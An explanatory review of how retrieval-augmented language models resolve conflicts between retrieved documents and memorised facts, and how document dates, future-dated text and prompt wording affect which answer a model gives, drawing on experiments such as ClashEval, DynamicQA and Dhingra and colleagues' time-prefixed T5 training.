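# Document Dates, Memorised Facts and Future-Dated Text in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models

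## Retrieved text, memorised facts and the dates attached to them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and a language model then answers a question with those documents in its input. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can state many facts without any document because training leaves traces of them in its numerical weights. The weights stop changing when training ends, so some of these facts become outdated, for example when a company changes its chief executive. Retrieval is the usual way to supply newer facts, but the fetched text and the weights may lead to different answers. The document's date might affect which answer the model gives. A page from last month seems like better evidence about who runs a company than anything a model learned a year earlier, but a false page can also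 be dated last month, or even next year.

### How a RAG system answers a question

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system paired a text generator, whose roughly 400 million weights they called its parametric memory, with a searchable index of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages. Because the index is separate from the weights, an operator can replace it with a newer one as the world changes without changing the generator.

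To illustrate the steps, suppose that a user asks a model on 7 October 2026 who heads Apple, and that the model's training data ends in January 2026. John Ternus took over from Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive on 1 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026).

The system first retrieves documents related to the question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which an encoder turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors (lists of numbers). The system scores each document by how closely its vector matches the question's, usually using the cosine of the angle between them or their dot product, and keeps the *k* highest-scoring documents. For the Apple question, these might include a news report on Ternus from September and a profile of Cook from 2023, since both are about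 who runs Apple. The score has no separate term for time, so a document's date affects it only as far as the encoder picks up something about it from the document's words.

Some systems then rerank the candidates with a second model, which reads the question together with each one. Lewis and colleagues did not use this step. An operator who wants newer pages to come first can add that preference during reranking.

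In the last step, generation, the model receives the question and the remaining documents as one stretch of text and writes the answer. It also uses what it memorised in training. On a standard set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, which a program that only copied from passages could not do. For the Apple question, the model therefore has "John Ternus" from the September report and "Tim Cook" from its weights.

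### Conflicts with memory, between documents and within memory

The facts that a model can state from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. A context-memory conflict occurs when the text in the model's context and its memory give different answers. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as one prevalent cause. The Apple question is an example, because "Tim Cook" was the right answer until the end of August. This is supersession, in which a newer fact replaces one that used to be true. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina as football world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. Only mutable facts, those that can change over time, can be superseded. Tim Cook's birthplace can't change, so a document that gives a new one either corrects an error or introduces one.

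Conflict can also arise between two documents, as when the September report and the 2023 profile both reach the generator. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) put unambiguous questions to Google Search and had people read up to ten results for each. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported more than one answer. Readers most often said they preferred an answer because more results supported it, and fewer cited the time of publication. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 5,781 samples covering six types of conflict, including temporal conflict, and found that seven models fell short on it.

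A model's memorised facts can also conflict with one another. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes this as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, mainly because its training data contained conflicting information. Pages from 2010 name Steve Jobs as the head of Apple and pages from 2020 name Tim Cook, so a model trained on both may give either name depending on how the question is worded.

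A model can compare dates when two documents disagree, but it usually has only one date when a document disagrees with its memory, because ordinary training does not label a fact in the weights with the time at which it held. If the generator has both the September report and the old profile and answers "Tim Cook", nobody can tell from the answer whether the name came from the weights or from the profile. An experiment that tests memory against retrieved text therefore has to leave the remembered answer out of that text.

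### Three dates and two senses of "future"

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The present date is the real date on which someone asks the question. The document date is the date a document gives for itself or for the facts in it, whether or not that date is true. The Apple example below shows all three. Its cutoff is an assumption, and its April and September events come from Xinhua's *John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook as Apple CEO* (2026).

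| Date | What happens | What an honest document of that date can report |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The model's training data ends | Cook is chief executive |
| 20 April 2026 | Apple announces the succession | Cook is chief executive, and Ternus is due to follow him |
| 1 September 2026 | The change takes effect | Ternus is chief executive |
| 7 October 2026 | The user asks the question | Ternus is chief executive |
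| March 2031 | Nothing yet | No such document can exist yet |

"The future" can mean the time after the model's training cutoff or the time after today. A document dated after the cutoff but no later than today is a post-cutoff document, and these documents account for most of retrieval's usefulness. A document dated after today is a future-dated document.

A model's memorised facts cannot contradict a claim about what happened between its training cutoff and today. The model learned that Cook was in charge as of January, which is compatible with Ternus being in charge in September. The two answers to the user's question differ, but the only remembered evidence against the new one is that chief executives seldom change in any given month, which is weak evidence. A page from September 2026 that replaced Ternus with an invented name would contradict the memorised facts no more than the true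 report does.

Whether a model can check a claim against memorised facts depends on the period the claim is about, which may differ from when the page was published. Xinhua's report, dated September 2026, also mentions that Cook joined Apple in 1998. If it had said 2005, a model could still have caught the mistake from memory.

No honest report can exist of an event after the present date, because nobody can have observed it. Honest text about March 2031 can be a forecast or a schedule, but text that presents an event of that month as having happened is false as a report, even if the event later occurs. A statement that begins as a schedule can become a report. In Apple's succession, for example, "Ternus takes over in September" was a schedule in May 2026, which the board could still have changed, and from 1 September it was news.

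Experimenters have not always distinguished the two senses. In *ConflictBank*, a large collection of artificial conflicts, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attached future time spans to some of their false claims so that the claims would not conflict with what models had already learned. One example has Elon Musk as chief executive of Google in 2035. The late year avoids a conflict with memorised facts, but it also puts the claim after the present date, which gives a model with access to that date a good reason to reject it. A training cutoff alone is not enough to distinguish such cases. For a model whose training ended in January 2026, a page dated March 2027 could be ordinary news or impossible, depending on the present date.

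### How dates reach the model

Three web pages about the change of CEO at Apple show where a document's date can appear. *Apple leadership page updated as John Ternus becomes the new CEO* (Mayo, 2026) has the date in three places: the words "Today is September 1st", a metadata field that gives the time of publication to the second, and a web address that contains 2026/09/01. The ABC News page has the date in its metadata but not in its address, which ends in a plain number. Xinhua's page has two dates, a San Francisco dateline of 1 September and a publication stamp of 01:57 on 2 September. If the stamp is in Beijing time, the two are consistent, and for some hours a reader in California could have opened a correctly dated page that showed the next day's date.

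Whether any of this reaches the generator depends on how the operator built the system. Many systems cut pages into short passages, as Lewis and colleagues did with Wikipedia at 100 words each, and a system may pass on a passage's text without the metadata or the address. The body of Xinhua's article places the handover on Tuesday, 1 September, but never states the year. A passage from its later paragraphs includes the years of Ternus's earlier promotions and moves (2001, 2013 and 2021) but not the date he became chief executive. A correctly dated page can therefore reach the generator as undated text. A date that does reach the generator may also be wrong, since whoever controls a page can write any date on it. Whether a retrieval system can check that date is a separate problem.

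A model has no internal clock. The operator can write today's date into the instructions that come before the conversation, the user can mention it, or the model can look it up if it has a tool for that. Otherwise the model has to infer the date from what it remembers of its training data or from the newest document it has been given. Models sometimes get this wrong. Google's Gemini 3, for example, doubted evidence dated after its training. When a model infers the date from its documents, a false late date on one of them may shift its estimate of today later and so make the false date look less suspicious.

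### Measuring the choice

The usual measure of which side wins is the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced. They took questions with a passage that contained the answer, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and counted what the model then did. In the notation of Su and colleagues, the original answer ratio (OAR) is the share of answers that match memory, the counter answer ratio (CAR) is the share that match the conflicting text, and

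memorization ratio = OAR / (OAR + CAR).

Suppose a model can answer 200 questions correctly from memory, and an experimenter gives it a conflicting passage for each. It gives the memorised answer to 60 questions and the passage's answer to 100. For the other 40, it gives a different answer or declines to answer. OAR is 30%, CAR is 50%, and the ratio is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5%. A lower ratio means that the model favours the passage over its memory more often.

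The ratio leaves out the 40 other answers, which is a weakness when testing the effect of dates. Suppose the experimenter adds a suspicious date to every passage, and the model now answers from memory on 30 questions, follows the passage on 50 and declines to answer the remaining 120. The ratio is still 37.5%, although the date has halved the number of misleading answers taken from the passage. Studies therefore need to report OAR and CAR alongside the ratio.

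The measure also assumes that the model had a memorised answer for the text to overrule. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, which leaves open whether it knew the answer or took it from the passage. Su and colleagues also required a correct answer without the evidence. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, some of the smaller models almost never answered from memory when a text gave the wrong author for a book. Several of them could not name a single author even without a conflicting text, so this result does not show that they trusted the text over their memory.

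### The claim and a comparison that would test it

The claim at issue is that language models' answers follow documents that carry dates over memory, most of all when the dates are late. A low memorization ratio on late-dated passages does not establish this, because the model might have followed the same passages without dates.

A test of this claim would compare the same text with no date, an early date and a late date. For example, the model whose training ended in January 2026 could be given the sentence "John Ternus is the chief executive of Apple" on its own, under the line "Published 3 September 2019" and under "Published 3 September 2026". The test would repeat this over many questions. If the date matters as the claim supposes, the ratio should be clearly lower under 2026 than under 2019, a year for which the model has memorised that Cook held the post. If all three versions give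 about the same ratio, the text explains it rather than the date, however low the ratio is.

Everything else has to stay fixed, including the exact wording of the question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that this wording alone could move a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points in their full set of templates (their abstract gives 80). Irrelevant extra text can matter too. In one older model with 2.8 billion weights, placing 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In newer families, such filler often had the opposite effect. A date line also adds text, so the undated version ought to carry a neutral line of similar length. Comparing the early and late versions with each other is cleaner than comparing either with the undated version,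 because they are equal in length and form.

Signs of recency in the text need the same care. The ABC News headline describes Ternus as "new" and taking over from Cook after 15 years, which marks the report as an update even without a date. If such phrases appear only in the late version, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of describing a change. Every version should also give the model the true current date. The experimenter can then add a fourth version, labelled "Published 3 September 2031". A model that simply favours later dates will follow it at least as often as the 2026 page, whereas a model that checks the document date against the current date should follow it less often.

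## Experiments in which undated text contradicts what a model remembers

Adding a late date to a passage can't make a model follow it much more often if the model already follows the undated version nearly every time. In some experiments with undated text, a model keeps its remembered answer on fewer than 1% of questions, and in others on more than 90%. Most of this variation comes from how the experimenters wrote the passage, chose the questions and worded the prompt.

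### Swapped names

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested question-answering models they had trained. The main one, a text generator called T5, learned from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, with one retrieved passage per query. To test the models, they replaced the answer in each passage, usually with another of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought.

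The model rarely gave the swapped-in answer to more than half of the questions. It gave the remembered answer to up to 20% of them, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so for up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither. The researchers read 40 of these and found that the model had made up almost half.

Much of this memory came from the question-answering training itself. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory, with the ratio on familiar material rising from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion. Worse search results during training also raised the ratio, presumably because a model learns to rely less on passages if they often lack the answer.

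The researchers nearly removed the habit by adding passages with swapped names to the training data, which cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9%. For a model trained to read several passages at once, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA, another set of questions.

### Coherent passages

Replacing a name in a passage leaves the other details pointing to the old answer. In an example from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, the text says that London is the capital of the United States and that the Washington Monument is in London, and ChatGPT answers "Washington D.C." Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed the paper's experiment to avoid this problem.

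The researchers asked each of eight models a question without any document and had it write a background passage for its answer. Then they replaced the answer with another of the same kind and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the replacement. For example, a model that named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind would get a passage about Jeff Dean in that job. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, because its memory of those answers was not firm. Finally, the model chose between the remembered answer, the new one and "uncertain".

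When the models saw only two invented passages, they mostly answered from those passages instead of from memory. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, the memorization ratio was between 1.7% and 4.6% for the five open models, 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM2. The models were instructed to answer from the evidence, which must partly explain this result, but with the same instruction they had tended to answer from memory when only a name in the passage was swapped.

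Fouilhé and colleagues found the same effect of coherence in 31 open-weight models in September 2026. They gave each model one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question, and then replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that made the same claim. The passage raised the share of answers that followed the text in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, the share rose from 48% to 94%. Adding a late date to the passage could therefore raise Qwen3-32B's share by at most 6 points, while an early date could lower it by much more. An experimenter who wants to see a late date raise the share needs to use the bare sentence or something about as weak.

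### Plausibility and confidence

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how far the text strayed from the truth. They had GPT-4o write questions from real pages about drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places, and kept 1,294 of the questions. They then altered the answer on each page by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

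Six models answered each question with and without the page. The middle columns below cover cases where the model was right without the page and the page was wrong. The last column covers cases where the model was wrong without the page and the page was right.

| Model | Followed the wrong page | Kept the right answer | Neither | Memorization ratio | Followed a right page when its own answer was wrong |
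|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 65% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 52% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 44% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 35% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 27% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 28% | 79.3% |

The abstract of *ClashEval* says models adopt false content over 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. Llama-3 followed wrong pages about 10 percentage points less often than GPT-3.5, despite an almost identical memorization ratio, because many more of its answers matched neither the page nor its memory. All six models followed right pages far more often than wrong ones, even though the pages weren't labelled as right or wrong.

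One factor was plausibility, as models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory (the right figure is 30). It accepted a page that gave 45 mg but went back to 20 when the page gave 300. It also remembered that a congressman became a committee chairman in 1975, and it accepted 1965 from the page but rejected 1899 and 2053. Because 2053 is both in the future and far from 1975, the test cannot show which of these mattered. Longpre and colleagues had seen something similar in T5. When they replaced a number or a date with a name, the model gave its remembered answer at least 83% of the time on familiar material.

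Wu and colleagues found that models followed the page less often when they were more confident in the remembered answer. They measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer without the page. The slope of this relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across all six subjects. At the steepest slope, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 90% follows the page 18 percentage points less often than one that gives it 50%. How well known an entity is may serve as a rough proxy for confidence. Of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 gave the remembered answer more often for countries whose names are more common in text, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern.

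A model's low confidence in its own answers can make a late date seem more influential than it is. Without an article, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the questions about news from March 2024 correctly and gave its answers an average probability of 0.47, compared with 0.82 for drug doses. When given the right article, it answered 97.1% correctly. Documents with late dates are often about events like these. If an experimenter compares them with older documents about older facts, the model will tend to follow the late-dated ones more often, even if it ignores the date line.

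Wu and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence to correct its errors. Their system answers twice, with and without the page, and keeps the answer whose probability ranks higher among answers of the same kind. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut the rate at which it adopted false values from 30.4% to 10.7% (a measure with a different base from the table's). But the rate at which it kept a wrong remembered answer despite a correct page rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. That increase matters in a system meant to supply newer facts, because some of the corrections it rejects would be updates.

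### When the remembered answer is also in the text

In the tests so far, the text supported only the new answer, but a search usually returns a mixture. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving each model both the invented passage and the background text it had written for its own answer. On PopQA, GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65.4% with one text on each side and 8.9% when both texts contradicted its own answer. ChatGPT's ratios were 43.0% and 3.7%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes.

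The size of the jump overstates the bias, because a reader with no preference would also move to 50% once one text supported each answer. By that standard, ChatGPT slightly favoured the new answer. The bias is clearer with two texts on each side, where all eight models were above 50%, from 53.9% for PaLM2 to 75.7% for Vicuna-33B. Some of this may reflect how the texts were written, since each model had written one of the two texts supporting the answer it remembered.

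The order of the texts had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the text for its remembered answer came first and 82.8% when the invented passage came first, so it favoured the last text. PaLM2 did the same, ChatGPT slightly favoured the first text, and GPT-4 hardly changed. If a retrieval system sorts its documents by date, a model that favours the last text would seem to favour the newest or the oldest, depending on the sort direction.

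The number of passages on each side also mattered. When two invented passages contradicted the remembered answer and one text supported it, GPT-4's ratio dropped to 50.3% and ChatGPT's to 30.0%. Real search results do not always offer a clear majority; in Liu and colleagues' collection, only 29% of the questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half of the results supported. Merely repeating a claim can also make models more likely to follow it. When Fouilhé and colleagues wrote the same false sentence twice in a row, all the models in Pythia, an older family, followed it between 85% and 97% of the time. In *ClashEval*, by contrast, Wu and colleagues added four documents on the same subject to the false one, and GPT-4o's rate of following the false one fell from 58.2% to 38.3%.

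*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) examines the more ordinary case in which the document is genuine and the model is wrong. The researchers asked models questions from six standard collections without a document and selected those on which the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the document. They then supplied the document and asked again. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer on 0.4% to 3.4% of these questions, depending on the collection, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B on 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, Llama2-7B changed to the right answer in 77.0% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 21.3%.

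Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved information is not a significant problem in practice. Their selection of questions favours that result, because a model is probably less sure of an answer it got wrong. They also chose the prompt that gave the best accuracy with documents, and the one they print tells the model to take its answer directly from the text. The near-zero figures therefore apply to models that were probably unsure of their remembered answers and were explicitly told to use the text.

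In the few failures, the wrong remembered answer was more likely to appear somewhere in the document. For Llama2-7B, it appeared in 32% to 88% of the cases in which the model kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. One document says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory and gave the same answer after reading the document. The researchers call this parametric bias.

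To test whether the name itself was responsible, they added the remembered answer after the document under the words "Unrelated text". This raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept on the Natural Questions collection from 1.4% to 12.5%. Blanking out the name where it already appeared in a document lowered the share, mostly by small amounts, but did not make the model more accurate overall, so some of the failures come from the model reading the document poorly.

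Honest reports of a change very often name the person or thing being replaced. A report that John Ternus took over from Tim Cook contains the answer an older model remembers, so this evidence suggests the model should be slightly less likely to adopt the new answer from it than from a page that mentions only Ternus. The wording also indicates that the old answer is out of date, but Kortukov and colleagues did not test the effect of that signal separately. Attackers also use such wording to present a false answer as an update.

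### Open models in 2026

The models in these earlier experiments are now two or more generations old. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models, some of the same age and others from the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They gave every model the same false sentences about capitals, sports, authors, company headquarters, founders and official languages. Overall, the models gave the remembered answer rather than the one in the text 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and use of memory, partly because small models remembered fewer of the facts to begin with.

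27 of the 31 models followed the text at least 90% of the time when given coherent passages instead of single sentences. Three of the four exceptions were the Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions, which followed the text 71% to 76% of the time. Instruction training had no consistent effect across model families. It raised the use of memory by an average of 20.9 points in the three Ministral-3 models and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

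The wording of the prompt had its largest effect in Qwen3-14B, which never gave the remembered capital when the prompt ended in question-and-answer form. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", the model gave the remembered capital 95.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues had found a smaller effect in GPT-4, which followed documents less when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement.

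Inside the models, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output). Fouilhé and colleagues also describe work by Li, Chen and Tong (2025) on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Some heads favour the answer in the text and others the remembered answer, but the same head can switch when the conflict changes slightly. This fits the large effects of wording and does not support the idea that a model relies on the text to a fixed degree.

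These figures are a limited baseline for the systems people use. The largest model had 32 billion weights, none was a closed commercial model, and each had to complete a raw line of text in at most ten tokens, without the usual chat format or time to reason. The researchers also treated each fact as having one answer that did not change over time.

### Facts that change over time

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models accept a new value less readily for a fact that can change, such as a company's chief executive, than for one that cannot, such as a person's birthplace. Models that reasoned about supersession would show the reverse pattern, even with undated pages, because only the first kind of fact can have changed since training.

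They took questions from PopQA and counted how often editors had changed the relevant entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. They classed facts with no edits as static and those with more than one as temporal. A smaller group of disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles on which editors had reversed one another's changes. For each static or temporal fact, they took a passage from Wikipedia and made a second version with a similar but different answer. Three models with about 7 billion weights each answered every question without a passage and then with each version. In the table, "persuaded" means that the model changed to the passage's answer, and "stubborn" means that it repeated its own answer although the passage gave another.

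| Type of fact | Outcome | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Persuaded | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Static | Stubborn | 6.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Temporal | Persuaded | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Temporal | Stubborn | 9.4% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

All three models switched to the passage's answer 17 to 19 points less often for temporal facts. The number of edits predicted whether a passage would change a model's answer better than the other features the researchers compared, including the subject's popularity. It was still a weak predictor, and all the features together explained about 14% of the variation.

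The stubborn cases increased much less, by between 0.6 and 3.2 points, so most of the drop in persuaded cases did not come from models keeping their remembered answer. In the remaining cases, the model either had agreed with the passage from the start or gave some other answer. Dividing the stubborn cases by the total of stubborn and persuaded cases gives a figure close to a memorization ratio. For Llama-2, this figure is 7% for static facts and 13% for temporal ones, and it is also higher for temporal facts in the other two models. This agrees with the earlier result, but the preference for memory is much smaller than the difference in persuasion suggests.

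Without a passage, the models also answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so the experiment mostly compares passages with wrong guesses rather than correct memories. Half of the passages were unaltered, and a model that switched to their answers was correcting its own error. Wikidata edits are also an imperfect sign that a fact has changed, since an editor may be fixing a mistake. Marjanović and colleagues expected weaker effects in larger models but did not have the computing power to test them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, repeats the finding without adding larger models.

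The experiment is still evidence against the idea that models revise changeable facts more readily than fixed ones without being told of a change. It does not show how they respond when a page announces a change, because the altered passages give a new name without describing a handover.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training left the models with several competing answers to temporal questions, which makes it harder for a passage to establish a new one. In support of this, the models assigned the passage's answer a lower probability before reading it for temporal facts than for static ones. But the variation in a model's answers over repeated attempts, which the researchers measured as a sign of such competition, did not correlate with how much the passage influenced the model. Another possibility is that Wikipedia passages about changing facts are harder to read because they list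 several candidates, such as all the clubs a footballer has played for, and the remembered answer may be among them.

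## Dhingra et al.: training a language model with dates

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training can leave a model with several competing answers to one question. If so, dates on the training text might keep those answers separate. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested this at Google Research in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They put the year in front of each training sentence, and the resulting model recalled facts that change over time slightly better than a model trained on the same sentences without years. Both models answered from memory, with no retrieved documents, so the experiment tested whether a date can select among the facts a model has stored.

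### Three faults of training without dates

Dhingra and colleagues call the first fault averaging. In some news articles LeBron James plays for the Cleveland Cavaliers, and in others he plays for the Los Angeles Lakers. Without the articles' dates, the two statements conflict, and the model may have low confidence in both answers.

A little probability shows why more training does not help. Let *x* be a sentence with a gap, *y* the missing words and *t* the year of writing. A model that never sees *t* learns

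P(y | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · P(y | x, t),

which is an average over years, weighted by how much of the relevant text comes from each. Suppose that 70% of the sentences about James's team date from his Cavaliers years and 30% from his Lakers years. The best prediction the model can learn is then 70% Cavaliers and 30% Lakers, although a reader who knew the year could usually have been certain. The 70/30 split describes the undated text correctly, so the model has no error left to correct.

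Forgetting happens because web collections contain fewer old documents than recent ones. People publish more each year and also update old pages. A model may therefore fail to memorise a fact that was true only during a period with few documents.

The last fault, poor temporal calibration, affects answers to questions about the time after training. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Alaska will almost certainly have the same capital in twenty years, but nobody can say who its governor will be, so a model should stay confident about the capital and become less confident about the governor. How often a fact changes also affects how much weight to give a later document about it.

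### A year in front of the text

The remedy is to train the model to predict the missing words y from both the sentence x and the year t. The model then learns P(y | x, t; θ), where θ is its weights. Dhingra and colleagues used T5, the text generator that Longpre and colleagues also tested. T5 takes any text as input, so supplying the year only required adding a string such as "year: 2014" to the front of the sentence.

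The training sentences came from CustomNews, a corpus of web pages that an earlier project had identified as news and dated from their URLs or page code. The researchers sampled a million articles from each year from 2010 to 2020, split them into sentences and hid a name or a date in each one. In a sentence from 2017, for example, the model had to work out which country's election could hurt the euro. The answer was France, but in another year it might have been a different country. Sampling the same number of articles from every year was meant to keep the model from forgetting facts from underrepresented years, and the date prefix was meant to stop it from averaging conflicting answers across years.

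To test recall of facts that change, the researchers built TempLAMA from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata. They looked for subjects with a relation that had changed over time and chose the nine relations with the most such subjects: sports team, position held, employer, political party, head coach, school attended, chairperson, head of government and owner. They wrote a sentence template for each relation, filled it with the 1,000 most frequent subjects and made a separate query for every year in which a fact held. This gave 50,310 fill-in queries for 2010 to 2020. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for X" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

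They then compared three ways of training on the news from 2010 to 2018. They trained the Uniform model on all the sentences in shuffled order without years, and the Temporal model on the same sentences with the year in front. Yearly was a set of nine models, each trained on one year's news. Every query went to the model for its year, or to the 2018 model if the year was later. All of the models started from a pretrained T5 model and trained for another 300,000 steps. About one training example in a thousand was a TempLAMA query, which taught the models the format. No subject appeared in both the training and the test queries, so the models had to get the tested facts from the news or from T5's earlier training.

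### What the year changed

The researchers scored answers with token-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the right answer is "Liverpool F.C." and a model writes "Liverpool", its precision is 1, because its only word is correct, and its recall is 1/2, because it gave one of the two correct words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or about 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. For the news they also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. This is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between, so lower is better.

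| Model | Weights | TempLAMA F1, 2010–18 | TempLAMA F1, 2019–20 | News F1, 2010–18 | News F1, 2019–20 | News perplexity, 2010–18 | News perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Yearly | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Temporal | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

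On TempLAMA, the Temporal model scored 1.5 points higher than the Uniform model for the years they had trained on and 2.4 points higher for the two later years. These gains are small given that the Uniform model did not receive the year and so had to give the same answer about Ronaldo for 2012 and 2019. The benefit also depended on model size. Over all years, a version with 110 million weights scored 20.5 with the prefix and 20.7 without it, while a version with 11 billion weights scored 30.5 with it and 28.4 without it.

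Individual answers fit the averaging explanation. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, the Uniform model answered Theresa May and the Temporal model answered David Cameron. Asked what position May held in 2014, the Uniform model answered prime minister and the Temporal model correctly answered home secretary. The Uniform model's answers were true of a different year, usually one when the person was in the news more. It did relatively well on facts that lasted a long time, but worse than the Yearly models on facts that lasted less than five years. The Yearly models showed forgetting, with scores that dropped as the test year moved away from the training year in either direction, more steeply for later years.

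Dhingra and colleagues report that none of the models predicted TempLAMA facts that changed after the training period, so the gain for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same. Jerome Powell replaced Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2018. Asked who held the post in 2019, the Temporal model answered Powell and the Uniform model answered Yellen. The later year led the Temporal model to the newest answer it had learned, but the model could not give an answer it had never learned.

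One of the printed examples looks like an exception. For 2019, the Temporal model placed Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party, which he began to lead that March. The original T5 was trained on web text collected in April 2019, which could have mentioned this. The Temporal model had therefore already seen some text from the first months of 2019, but so had the models it was compared with.

Perplexity on ordinary news followed a similar pattern. Moving to the unseen years raised it by 23% for the Uniform model, 20% for the Temporal model and 71% for the Yearly models. The researchers concluded that for predicting text in general, having more training data matters more than having data from the right year.

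The prefixes also made the model easier to update. When the researchers continued training on a mixture of news from 2019 and earlier years, the Uniform model improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010 to 2018. The Temporal model got only slightly worse on those years as long as the new material made up no more than 60% of the mixture. With an equal mixture, it needed 10,000 further steps to match a Temporal model retrained from scratch for 300,000. This is plausibly because a sentence about 2019 no longer conflicts with one about 2014 when each is labelled with its year.

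### Confidence about years after training

Dhingra and colleagues also asked the models about years as late as 2029. They could not mark these answers right or wrong, so they looked at how the models' confidence changed.

In one test, they took the TempLAMA queries that each model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the year to each year from 2019 to 2029, and recorded the log probability that the model gave to its 2018 answer. For the models without prefixes, they began the query with a phrase such as "In 2025,". Every model became less confident as the year moved later. The Temporal model lost confidence faster on facts with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than on facts with only one. It had apparently learned from the years before 2019 that some facts change often, and extended that pattern to years outside its training data. The grouping does not quite suit this purpose, because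 it also counts changes in 2019 and 2020 that the model could not have learned.

For the other test, the researchers wrote 86 queries whose answer had to be one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries. They sorted the queries by how often the answer should change. The host city of the NBA All-Star Game changes frequently, the city where a particular athlete plays changes rarely, and the location of the Space Needle never changes. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions,

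H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

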